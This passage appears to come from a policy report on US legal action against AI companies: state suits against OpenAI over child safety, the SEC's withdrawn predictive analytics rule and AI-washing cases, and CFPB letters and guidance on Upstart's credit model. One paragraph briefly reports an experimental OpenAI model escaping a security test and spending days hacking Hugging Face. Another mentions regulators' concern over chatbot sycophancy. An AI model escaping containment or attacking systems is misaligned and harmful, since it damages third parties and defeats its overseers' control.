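These terms resemble a regulation for a single company. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) notes that the parties put them in an "assurance of discontinuance", a document filed with a court in place of a court order. No judge decided whether Massachusetts law requires lenders to test their models. Other lenders have a reason to start testing, but if the state sued them, they could still argue that the law doesn't require it.

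### Letters first

Attorneys general often write to companies before they sue. In December 2025 a bipartisan group asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others for better quality control and safeguards in their chatbots, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). In June 2026 the same coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI, as eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports. They wanted records on its advertising, handling of health data and treatment of minors, and on its chatbot's "sycophancy", or habit of telling users what they want to hear.

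In July, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, 15 states sent OpenAI a sharper letter, described in the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show that it had them under control. Six of the 15 states were among the eight that sued on October 14.

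OpenAI changed its products over this period. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the ChatGPT version involved in many of the incidents Florida complains of, and in August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. It is hard to credit the letters for either change, because OpenAI also faced dozens of private lawsuits, and in August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over children's safety on social media. Lawsuits and a competitor's settlement probably worry a company more than letters do.

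### Florida goes first

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued five OpenAI entities, and chief executive Sam Altman personally, in a state court in rural Highlands County. The first four of the suit's ten counts are based on the state's consumer protection statute. Most of the others are based on negligence and product liability law, and another is a claim that ChatGPT is a public nuisance.

Florida's central claim is that OpenAI told families ChatGPT was safe while knowing that it could encourage self-harm, help plan violence and make teenagers dependent on it. The state also alleges that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Florida could have sued over this under COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, but instead argued that breaking COPPA is an unfair practice under Florida law and disclaimed any federal claim.

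OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court, arguing that it raised federal questions. In September a federal judge sent it back for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling settled only which court will hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides Florida's claims.

Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). No ruling seems to have followed.

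Florida says tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a judge counted one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, before any damages.

### Eight states on one day

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They filed separately but use the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Like Florida, they mainly claim that OpenAI made unfounded promises of safety, and they also object to its collection of children's data.

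Some states added claims of their own. Montana relies partly on its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count, prompted by the Hugging Face hack, over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on advanced model testing, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

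OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including break reminders and parental controls. It told the Associated Press that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry", "not just one company" (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures are a weak answer, since the states are complaining about the minority of users who came to harm.

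Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, and California sued on November 16, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance. Oregon had also sued by the next day (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI broke any state's consumer law.

The states' claims against OpenAI will be harder to win than a case like Pieces. A court can test an error rate like the one in Pieces against evidence, but OpenAI will presumably argue that "built with safety in mind" is a general assurance that no reasonable user takes as a guarantee. The states' best reply is to show that OpenAI knew of specific dangers to children and did not disclose them.

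### Speed, and no rule to strike down

An attorney general can act quickly. Iowa sued over the Hugging Face hack about three months after it happened, while the FTC took 21 months to write its rule on fake reviews. A defendant can fight the case, but there is no rule for a court to vacate. General consumer laws are also an awkward target for the federal campaign against state AI laws, since they apply to car dealers as well as chatbots.

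The states are also less exposed to a change of administration. Massachusetts and Texas have very different politics, yet both acted against AI companies under general law, and enforcers cooperate across party lines. Andrews reports in *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation* that Jared Rinehimer, an assistant attorney general in Massachusetts, said the states doing this work all talk to one another.

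### Fifty enforcers, most of them elected

The same independence leads to much duplication and possible conflict. About a dozen state courts may now judge largely the same conduct by OpenAI under different statutes. One could order the company to keep minors off ChatGPT, while another could accept a teen version with parental controls. A single Florida county judge could also halt development of a product used around the world, without a public comment period or technical staff to assess the consequences.

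Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, so these officials have a reason to choose famous defendants and popular causes. The eight states sued less than three weeks before the November elections, when six of them were choosing an attorney general. Seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans, though the Democratic attorneys general of California and Oregon sued a month later. None of this makes the claims wrong, and ChatGPT is an obvious first target if, as the states allege, it has nearly half the American market, but children using less famous chatbots may be in just as much danger.

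Private lawyers also help choose cases. The firm Keller Postman signed Florida's complaint alongside the state's lawyers. States often pay outside firms a share of the recovery. This lets a small office sue a huge company, but it favors cases with large payouts over cases like Pieces.

Meta's settlement did not bind its competitors, and Meta soon urged them to adopt similar safety measures. A company that opposes an industry-wide rule may start to want one when it alone has duties.

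### Did the companies have fair notice?

Companies sued under general laws often object that they had no notice of what the law required. Due process forbids the government to punish conduct without fair warning, and the word "unfair" gives a software engineer little guidance. No statute in Massachusetts told lenders how to test a model for disparate impact, and Florida had no standard for how much safety testing a chatbot needs. In the companies' view, the attorney general is inventing a rule and applying it to past conduct. A lawyer at the law firm Orrick told Andrews that few court decisions have settled what traditional laws mean for AI.

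The usual reply comes from *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). The FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham under Section 5 over its poor data security after hackers broke into its systems three times. Wyndham argued that the agency had never published a security standard. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled only to fair notice that the statute *could* cover its conduct, and that it had this notice at least after the second break-in. State courts don't have to follow the decision, but its reasoning applies easily to state cases. Massachusetts can also point to its attorney general's April 2024 advisory, which explains that existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI, although Earnest had by then been using its process for about ten years.

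The strength of the objection depends on the claim. It fails for Pieces, which chose its own number and should have known without a regulator's guidance that the number had to be accurate. It is also weak for the data OpenAI allegedly took from young children, because the COPPA Rule spells out what parental consent requires. It is stronger for Earnest's failure to test, and strongest for claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT unsafely, because experts disagree about how much testing is enough.

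A state can also win an injunction and then lose it on appeal because the wording is too vague. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data security program, because the order didn't identify any specific act the lab had to stop. An injunction against building models without "independent guardrails" could fail for the same reason unless the judge spells out what the guardrails are.

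Some attorneys general could give companies clearer warning by writing regulations, as the Massachusetts consumer statute allows its attorney general to do. But a regulation on testing AI models would take longer than a lawsuit under general law, and it would give the industry and the federal government a specific rule to challenge.

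## The SEC's abandoned rule on predictive analytics and its fraud cases

The SEC tried to write a rule on AI while it was using existing law to bring cases against companies that lied about their AI products. The rule would have covered software that steers investors towards choices that earn a firm more money. The SEC withdrew the unfinished rule in June 2025 but has kept bringing the fraud cases under new leadership.

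### How a trading app profits from a nudge

Many trading apps charge no commission. They earn money when customers trade, because the firms that execute the orders pay the apps for sending them. An app therefore has a reason to send the alerts that make people trade most, even though frequent trading tends to lower a small investor's returns.

Suppose an app sends price alerts to a random half of its customers. Those customers make five trades a month, while the others make three. If the app earns 50 cents a trade and has a million customers, alerting all of them would bring in $1 million a month more than alerting none. A machine-learning model trained to increase revenue could find such alerts without anyone planning it, and learn which wording gets each customer to trade more.

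In January 2021 amateur investors, many of them using trading apps, rushed to buy shares in GameStop, a struggling video game retailer. That August the SEC asked for public comment on the apps' features. It proposed its predictive analytics rule on July 26, 2023, by a 3–2 vote along party lines, according to ICI, the trade association for investment funds. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, argued in the *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that the law protects investors when a firm gives advice or makes a recommendation, but may not when an app merely nudges them.

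### What the rule would have required

Three definitions in the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) set the rule's reach.

- A "covered technology" was any analytical or computational method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes".
- An "investor interaction" was almost any communication with an investor, including advertisements and alerts, and also trading on a client's behalf. Basic customer service, such as password resets, did not count.
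- A "conflict of interest" existed whenever the technology took account of any interest of the firm or its staff, even as one factor among thousands.

The SEC's proposed rule would have required brokers, who carry out customers' trades, and investment advisers to test their technology for conflicts of interest and determine whether any conflict put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. Firms would have had to promptly eliminate any such conflict or neutralize its effect.

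The SEC's main example was a robo-adviser, a service that manages portfolios by algorithm, that might steer clients into the firm's own funds when cheaper or more suitable ones are available. The firm could have eliminated this conflict of interest by removing any data that identifies its own funds. It could have neutralized the conflict by giving cost and risk-adjusted returns so much weight that the firm's interest no longer affected the result. A trading app could likewise have stopped its model from optimizing for revenue, but replacing revenue with a stand-in such as the number of trades would not have been enough.

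The rule would not have required firms to fix every conflict. For example, an app might tell customers to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only after they had withdrawn a certain amount of money. The firm has an interest in stopping withdrawals, but the message may well help customers who would otherwise panic.

Firms could not have satisfied the rule by disclosing a conflict, a sharp break with the usual approach of US securities law. The SEC argued that disclosures about a model that keeps learning customers' habits would be long, technical and constantly changing. The argument against relying on disclosure is particularly good for nudges, since a customer can know that an app profits from its alerts and still respond to them.

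### Why commenters called it too broad

The SEC received nearly 100 written submissions by the October 2023 deadline, mostly from industry and institutional commenters who strongly opposed the rule, according to Markets Media, a trade news site. The rule defined covered technology so broadly that, by the SEC's own account, it would include a spreadsheet that used past market returns to recommend a mix of assets.

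In *Through the Looking Glass*, Peirce (2023), one of the two dissenting commissioners, accused the majority of "banning technologies we do not like". She argued that small firms would give up useful software because they could not afford the testing. The SEC estimated that a firm with complex technology would initially spend 350 hours on compliance, about nine weeks of one employee's time, and 175 hours a year after that. Peirce found these figures hard to reconcile with the work the proposal described.

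Opaque models posed a worse problem. The SEC acknowledged that a firm probably could not use a "black box" system if it could not identify all of the system's conflicts of interest. A language model trained on text from across the internet may have learned from the firm's own advertising, so the firm would struggle to show that its interests did not influence the model's output.

The critics were right that the proposed rule was too broad, but the SEC could have limited it to systems that a firm sets up to increase its own revenue or its customers' trading volume. That would have covered the trading app and excluded most spreadsheets. The SEC itself had asked whether to exclude models that use very large datasets if the firm had no reason to think the data favored it.

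### A lawsuit over a different rule

The analytics proposal relied on a section of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act that the SEC also used to adopt rules in August 2023 requiring hedge funds and private equity funds to disclose more about their fees. In June 2024 a federal appeals court vacated the fee rules, holding that the section covers only "retail customers", as Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Power to Regulate Hedge Funds Dealt Blow by Appeals Court* (2024) reports.

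The ruling would not have blocked the whole proposal, because the part on brokers already applied only to individuals and the SEC could have removed hedge fund investors from the part on advisers. Industry groups posed a greater threat by arguing that the section covered only advice and recommendations. Peirce had also questioned the SEC's authority to go further with brokers. If a court agreed, the SEC could not regulate nudges, which were the main reason for the rule. Three weeks after the hedge fund decision, *Loper Bright* let judges decide such questions without deferring to the agency.

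Gensler had already asked the staff to reconsider the proposal. By July 2024 the SEC planned to issue a second version around October, according to Orrick's *SEC to issue second rounds of NPRM for RIA custody rule* (2024). The SEC had not issued it when Gensler left in January 2025.

On June 12, 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others, on subjects including cybersecurity and the safekeeping of clients' assets. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency did not intend to finish any of them and would start again with a new proposal if it changed its mind. The law firm Carlton Fields links the decision to the freeze on new regulations that President Trump ordered when he took office. Proskauer thinks the spread of AI tools may still lead the SEC to act, though probably with a quite different rule.

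Almost two years of work produced no binding duty. The SEC could drop the proposal with only a notice, but repealing a final rule would have required another rulemaking.

### False claims about AI

The SEC began its cases over "AI washing", or false claims about using AI, while the proposal was still pending. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024).

Delphia, based in Toronto, claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies were "about to make it big". It did not have that capability, and it paid $225,000. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. The SEC also charged both with lacking adequate written compliance procedures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The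 SEC did not need a rule about AI to bring either case, because advisers may not make untrue statements of material fact in advertising on any subject.

Later cases reached individual executives. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey by a firm that defends companies against the SEC, describes two of them:

- **Kubient.** This advertising company claimed that its AI had checked hundreds of millions of rows of data for fake ad views, when it had analyzed no actual data. The SEC sued its former chief executive in September 2024. In a parallel criminal case, the executive pleaded guilty and received a prison sentence of a year and a day.
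- **Nate.** Albert Saniger, the founder of this shopping app, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases without human help, with a success rate of 93% to 97%. In April 2025, under new leadership, the SEC sued Saniger, alleging that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that call-center workers placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to parallel criminal charges. The case could be the first of its kind to reach trial, but there appears to have been no verdict by early December 2026.

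In August 2026 the SEC settled with GenesisAI, a start-up that ran a marketplace for AI products. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, projected revenue of up to $250 million a year, and advertised a customer waitlist that did not exist. The SEC alleged negligence, which is easier to prove than deliberate fraud, and filed the case in federal court, where *Jarkesy* would have required it to seek fraud penalties anyway. Cheishvili, the founder, agreed to pay about $109,000 in all, which is 2% of what investors put in, or about $27 each if they received all of it. Penalties of that size are a weak deterrent, although the prison sentence in the Kubient case is a much stronger one.

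These cases survived the change of administration, as did most of the FTC's Operation AI Comply, because lying to customers or investors is ordinary fraud. In February 2025 the SEC set up a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose work includes AI fraud. The SEC's current enforcement director describes the agency's approach as "back to basics".

### Which duties still cover steering

The fraud cases did not replace the rule. The SEC had a case over Delphia's claims only because they were false, but the proposed rule would have made Delphia test its system for conflicts of interest even if they had been true. Other laws cover part of what the rule would have done.

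Investment advisers, including robo-advisers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty. They must act in the client's best interest and either eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them well enough for the client to give informed consent. In 2022 three Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle an SEC case over their robo-adviser. The SEC alleged that they had not told clients that the service held part of their portfolios in cash because this earned money for a Schwab affiliate. The SEC also examines advisers, and in 2021 it reported that nearly all the robo-advisers it had examined received a letter listing deficiencies.

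Brokers have a narrower duty. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required them to act in an individual customer's best interest when they recommend an investment or strategy, whether a person or an algorithm produces the recommendation. They must also have procedures for identifying conflicts of interest and disclosing, reducing or eliminating them. Their other interactions with customers fall under general fraud law and the rules of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

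| Practice | Existing law | Withdrawn rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser lies about using AI | Fraud | Little or nothing added |
| Robo-adviser favors its firm's funds | Best-interest duty; disclosure and consent can deal with the conflict | Disclosure not enough |
| Broker's app recommends a risky trade | Best-interest duty | Testing and records added |
| Broker's app sends alerts that increase trading but recommend nothing | Fraud law and FINRA rules, but no best-interest duty | Firm must test, then fix any conflict that puts it first |

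The last row shows the gap that concerned Gensler, though it may be shrinking. Whether a message is a recommendation depends largely on whether a customer would reasonably see it as a call to act and how closely the firm has tailored it to that customer. A price alert sent to everyone who follows a stock is probably not a recommendation, but a personal message urging one customer to buy today probably is. As AI makes messages more personal, more of them should fall under the existing duty. The SEC could explain this in guidance or test it in court.

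A state can also set a higher standard for brokers, though it protects only that state's customers. In 2020, Massachusetts accused the trading app Robinhood of using game-like features to encourage inexperienced customers to trade. The complaint relied partly on the state's own fiduciary rule, which Robinhood challenged and the state's highest court upheld in 2023. In January 2024, Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million and change how it engages customers, in a settlement that also covered a data breach.

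Leniency has also helped the SEC reach many firms at once. In 2019, 79 firms returned more than $125 million under a program that spared advisers a penalty if they reported themselves and repaid clients. They had put clients into fund shares with higher fees without properly disclosing that they profited from doing so. The offer worked because the firms knew they had probably broken a clear duty. Trading apps have less reason to report themselves over alerts that may be lawful.

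### The complaint about regulation by enforcement

Critics accuse an agency of "regulation by enforcement" when it sues companies to establish what the law requires instead of writing a rule. They object that companies get no warning, that the public has no chance to comment, and that small firms may settle because they cannot afford to fight.

Critics made this complaint most strongly about crypto-assets. Securities law covers "investment contracts", which the Supreme Court defined in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946) as investments in a common enterprise with an expectation of profit from other people's efforts. Gensler argued that most crypto tokens met this test, and the SEC sued token issuers and exchanges that had not registered. Coinbase, a large exchange, asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for digital assets. The agency sued Coinbase in June 2023 and rejected the company's request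 that December.

Gensler answered that the law was already clear and that crypto firms were choosing not to follow it. The SEC had warned in 2017 that tokens could be securities, and *Chenery* leaves the choice between making a rule and bringing a case mainly to the agency. Judges in several cases rejected the defense that companies had no fair notice. In 2023, however, a judge held that the company Ripple broke the law when it sold its token to institutions, but not when it sold the token to the public on exchanges. In January 2025 a federal appeals court found that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal to write the rules Coinbase had requested, though it did not order the agency to write any. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase the next month.

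The complaint about regulation by enforcement has little force against the AI fraud cases, since companies need no new rule to know that they can't pass off call-center workers as AI. With predictive analytics, the SEC proposed a rule first, as its crypto critics had asked. Opponents, including Peirce, replied that existing law was enough. Both positions can be right, because an adviser's duties are clearer than a token's legal status. But if the SEC now sued a broker over nudges that don't amount to recommendations, the broker could cite Gensler's statement that existing protections may not cover customers who receive them, and point out that the agency withdrew the proposed rule meant to protect those customers.

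## The CFPB's no-action letters to Upstart and its guidance on credit algorithms

Lenders that use AI have clearer legal duties than trading apps that send alerts. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and entitles people to know why a lender refused them. The CFPB fills in the details through a binding rule, Regulation B. When lenders began using machine learning, the agency started by giving one of them, Upstart, two no-action letters rather than writing a new rule. It later published guidance on how lenders with complex models must explain refusals. By mid-2025, neither the letters nor the guidance remained in effect.

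### Why Upstart asked for a letter

Upstart runs an online platform that banks use to make personal loans. Its model predicts how likely an applicant is to default and sets an interest rate to match. Applicants do not qualify if that rate is above the bank's limit. Most lenders rely on credit history, which counts against young people and recent immigrants, so Upstart added information about education and employment.

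Using that information was legally risky because colleges differ in their students' race as well as their graduates' earnings. A lender can defend a model that has a disparate impact if it serves a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory model would meet, but regulators had not specified how much testing was enough to show this. In its *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017), Upstart told the CFPB that this uncertainty had made it harder for the company to raise capital and had made it wary of marketing more widely.

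Upstart had already arranged more than 80,000 loans, worth over $1 billion, since launching them in 2014. The CFPB had said it would not give no-action letters to established products, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFPB's First No-Action Letter* (2017) suggests that it relaxed that limit for Upstart.

### What the CFPB promised

In the first letter, dated September 14, 2017, the CFPB (2017) wrote that its staff had "no present intention" to recommend action against Upstart's model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The letter was to last three years and covered the model only as Upstart had described it. Staff could revoke it at any time for any reason, and could pursue past conduct if Upstart had misstated the facts or broken its commitments.

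Borrowers could still sue. The act protects a lender that follows an official CFPB interpretation in good faith, even if a court later rejects that interpretation, but the CFPB stated that the letter was not an interpretation of any kind. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the benefits of such letters a "slender reed".

On November 30, 2020, Upstart got a firmer promise, this time from the CFPB itself and not just its staff. The agency promised that for another three years it would not act against Upstart over discrimination by the model, or under its power to police unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Orrick's *CFPB issues automated underwriting NAL to Fintech* (2020) does not include the duty to explain refusals in its list of the provisions covered.

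In return, Upstart had been sending the CFPB quarterly reports and had agreed to warn it before using new variables. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020), the second letter also required Upstart to hand over technical documentation, test the model's accuracy and unequal effects by group, and research less discriminatory alternatives. Upstart also had to give the agency the code it used for this work. Most of the detail stayed confidential.

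### More approvals at lower rates

The CFPB published the first results in August 2019, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical traditional model that used only ordinary application and credit-file data, without machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average annual percentage rate (APR) on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every race, ethnicity and sex group tested.

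In its application for the second letter, Upstart (2020) reported larger gains for the following year.

| Upstart's model compared with a traditional one | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra approvals, all applicants | 27% | 44% |
| Reduction in APR, all applicants | 3.57 points | 4.79 points |
| Extra approvals, credit scores of 620–660 | 95% | 105% |
| Reduction in APR, credit scores of 620–660 | 5.42 points | 6.93 points |

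In the test that Upstart described in 2017, its model charged a sample of Upstart borrowers an average rate of 16.7%, while the traditional model would have charged them 23.5%. The lower rate saves about $1,500 on a three-year loan of $12,000. The sample favored Upstart because it included only people who had accepted its price. When Upstart included all its applicants, the gap fell from 6.8 percentage points to 5.6.

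The figures deserve some caution because Upstart built both its own model and the traditional model it was compared with, and the CFPB did not replicate the analysis. A big bank's model may be harder to beat than a simple benchmark. The results also combined the effects of the new data and machine learning, so they could not show how much the education data, which critics objected to, contributed.

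Upstart found no disparities that called for further analysis, but this result is limited because the company compared its model with a traditional one, which may itself favor white applicants. Suppose a traditional model approves 50 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants. A new model that approves 30% more of each group would approve 65 white applicants and 39 Black applicants, widening the gap from 20 to 26.

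### The price of a degree from Howard

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test of Upstart's website. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the group requested quotes for an imaginary 24-year-old New Yorker who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans, and changed only the college the borrower had attended. A graduate of New York University would have paid $3,499 less over the life of the loan than a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, and $1,724 less than a graduate of New Mexico State, which serves many Hispanic students.

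Upstart replied that the group had submitted 26 requests over two and a half months using one real person's credit report. It said changes in the report and in the model explained about half the differences, and that the Howard graduate got a better rate than about half the other imaginary applicants. The group denied that the credit score had changed in any relevant way during the test.

A few quotes can't show how a model with more than 1,500 variables treats a whole population. Upstart's answers to Democratic senators provided better evidence. Upstart had been sorting about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by their incoming students' average admission-test scores, and over 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. The senators also questioned the lender Earnest, according to a review published by Senator Warren's office. Massachusetts later made Earnest drop its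 own college variable.

Upstart then stopped using test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' earnings. It also adjusted the earnings figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats it like any other college whose graduates earn 10% more than average.

Upstart made these changes after the senators' inquiry and talks with the advocates, more than two years after it began reporting to the CFPB. In July 2020 the senators asked the CFPB to act on their concerns. Four months later the CFPB gave Upstart the second letter.

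### What an outside monitor found

The day after that letter, Upstart signed an agreement with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group. Under the agreement, Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, would test the model with outside statisticians and publish reports.

Relman Colfax's last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no evidence that any single variable served as a close stand-in for race, sex or age, though its methods could not rule out combinations of variables that did. It also found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. This gap does not prove illegal discrimination, partly because the comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness, as Relman Colfax had explained in its second report. According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart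 says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge" with roots in decades of racial inequity.

The monitor also found an alternative model that would probably have been workable and narrowed the gap. But Upstart had replaced its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same search to newer versions.

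Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two disagreed about when an alternative model is accurate enough to adopt. Suppose the current model scores 80 on some measure of accuracy, with a margin of error of two points, and a fairer model scores 79. The monitor would treat the two models as comparable, since the difference could be due to chance. Upstart thought this approach would sacrifice too much accuracy. The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the current model exactly, lenders will rarely, if ever, adopt one, however much they test. It conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

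Upstart proposed its own alternative, which the monitor did not validate. In 2024, Upstart, the monitor, and the two advocacy groups asked regulators for guidance on testing. Upstart had raised much the same problem in its first application seven years earlier.

### Why Upstart gave the letter up

The CFPB's no-action letter covered a particular model, but Upstart kept changing it and had released nine major versions by 2020. On April 13, 2022, the company notified the agency that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables. The CFPB wanted time to review them, so Upstart asked to end the letter early (CFPB, 2022). The agency terminated the letter on June 8, almost 18 months before it was due to expire.

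Upstart said it needed to keep its risk models accurate during a period of significant economic change, and also mentioned changing priorities at the CFPB. The agency, by then under a director appointed by President Biden, called the letter "special regulatory treatment". It also worried that the public could misread the letter, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022).

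Later that month the CFPB also ended its "sandbox" approval of Payactiv, which gives workers early access to their wages, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022) reports. Unlike a no-action letter, a sandbox approval could protect a company from private lawsuits. In September 2022 the CFPB scrapped both its no-action letter and sandbox policies, having concluded that they did not encourage innovation that helped consumers.

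### What the CFPB learned and what Upstart gained

When the CFPB issued the first letter, it expected the data to improve its understanding of how alternative information affects access to credit. It did get details of a commercial model that Upstart would not have published, without first having to decide what every lender should report. If it had written a rule in 2017, it would have had to make that decision with little evidence.

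But the public learned little beyond the 2019 summary, and the agency never turned the data into a testing standard. The CFPB can also order companies to answer questions, as it did with five "buy now, pay later" lenders in 2021. Companies that volunteer for scrutiny probably expect to do well, whereas an order could have collected comparable data from several AI lenders, including any whose models performed badly.

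The no-action letter gave Upstart more than legal protection. In August 2019 Upstart was still the only company with one, according to Banking Dive. It had pledged not to claim the CFPB's endorsement, but its chief executive told Future Nexus that the letter "validates" lending with AI and alternative data. When the CFPB published the company's unreplicated results, Upstart introduced them with "According to the CFPB". A rival with an equally good model had nothing similar to show investors or partner banks.

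Upstart went public two weeks after it received the second no-action letter, and in 2021 its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. It is impossible to tell how much the letters contributed to that growth, because investors were eager for technology companies at the time.

### Giving a reason for a refusal

Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days to tell a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons help people correct errors and improve their chances, and can expose discrimination. They are easy to give when a loan officer applies a short list of criteria. In its 2017 application, Upstart said its model processed variables "in concert", never in isolation, so it is hard to say which ones caused a refusal.

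The CFPB addressed credit algorithms in two circulars, which tell other enforcers how it reads the law. In Circular 2022-03, published less than two weeks before Upstart's letter ended, it took the position that a lender can't lawfully use a model, however complex, if the lender can't identify specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. Assas (2022) covered the circular and the end of Upstart's letter in the same issue of *Fintech Legal Report*, a law firm newsletter. In Circular 2023-03, the agency said that lenders may not choose the closest reason from the checklist on its sample form if it isn't the real reason.

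Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 20%, compared with 8% for a typical approved borrower. The lender's software attributes six points of the 12-point difference to the applicant's college, four to having started a job three months ago, and two to all the other variables.

| Reason given | Adequate? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our minimum score" | No | Regulation B expressly excludes this |
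| "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" | No | It is on the sample form, but income hardly mattered |
| "Education" | Probably not | The applicant might think the problem was the lack of a degree |
| "College attended; length of employment" | Yes | These two factors did most to cause the refusal |

The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, but it must name the factor even if the link to repaying a loan is unclear or embarrassing. An applicant who reads "college attended" can complain to a state attorney general, but would probably look for a better-paid job instead if the stated reason were "income insufficient."

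The software that assigns the points is the weak point, because different methods can divide the same difference in different ways when variables interact. The top reason may therefore depend on the method. The CFPB noted in 2022 that such explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, but it did not specify how.

### Sixty-seven documents in one day

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other documents, some dating back to 2011. The 67 documents were 8 policy statements, 7 interpretive rules, 13 advisory opinions and 39 other items, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025). The agency, now under President Trump's appointees, gave three reasons, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor: it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and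 where it reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and guidance is not binding.

Bankers welcomed the decision. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, said the CFPB had too often presented rules that required public comment as guidance, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* (2025). That complaint is weaker for the circulars on credit denials than for some of the other documents, because Regulation B already required lenders to give specific reasons and did not let them cite only a score.

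The withdrawal also covered new no-action letter and sandbox policies that the CFPB had published four months earlier, in the last days of the Biden administration. These policies restricted applications from companies with past enforcement actions and from those represented by former CFPB lawyers. The 2019 versions were already gone, so a company in Upstart's position no longer had a published process to follow.

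The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows how often the agency has reversed itself. The CFPB issued a policy on "abusive" practices in January 2020, rescinded it in March 2021, issued another in April 2023 and withdrew that one in 2025. A company that rebuilt its compliance program after each change would have done so four times in just over five years, even though the statute stayed the same.

Lenders still have to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require it. The CFPB changed Regulation B's treatment of disparate impact in 2026 but left this requirement in place. Refused applicants can sue for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but few will, because they can't tell whether the stated reasons are true.

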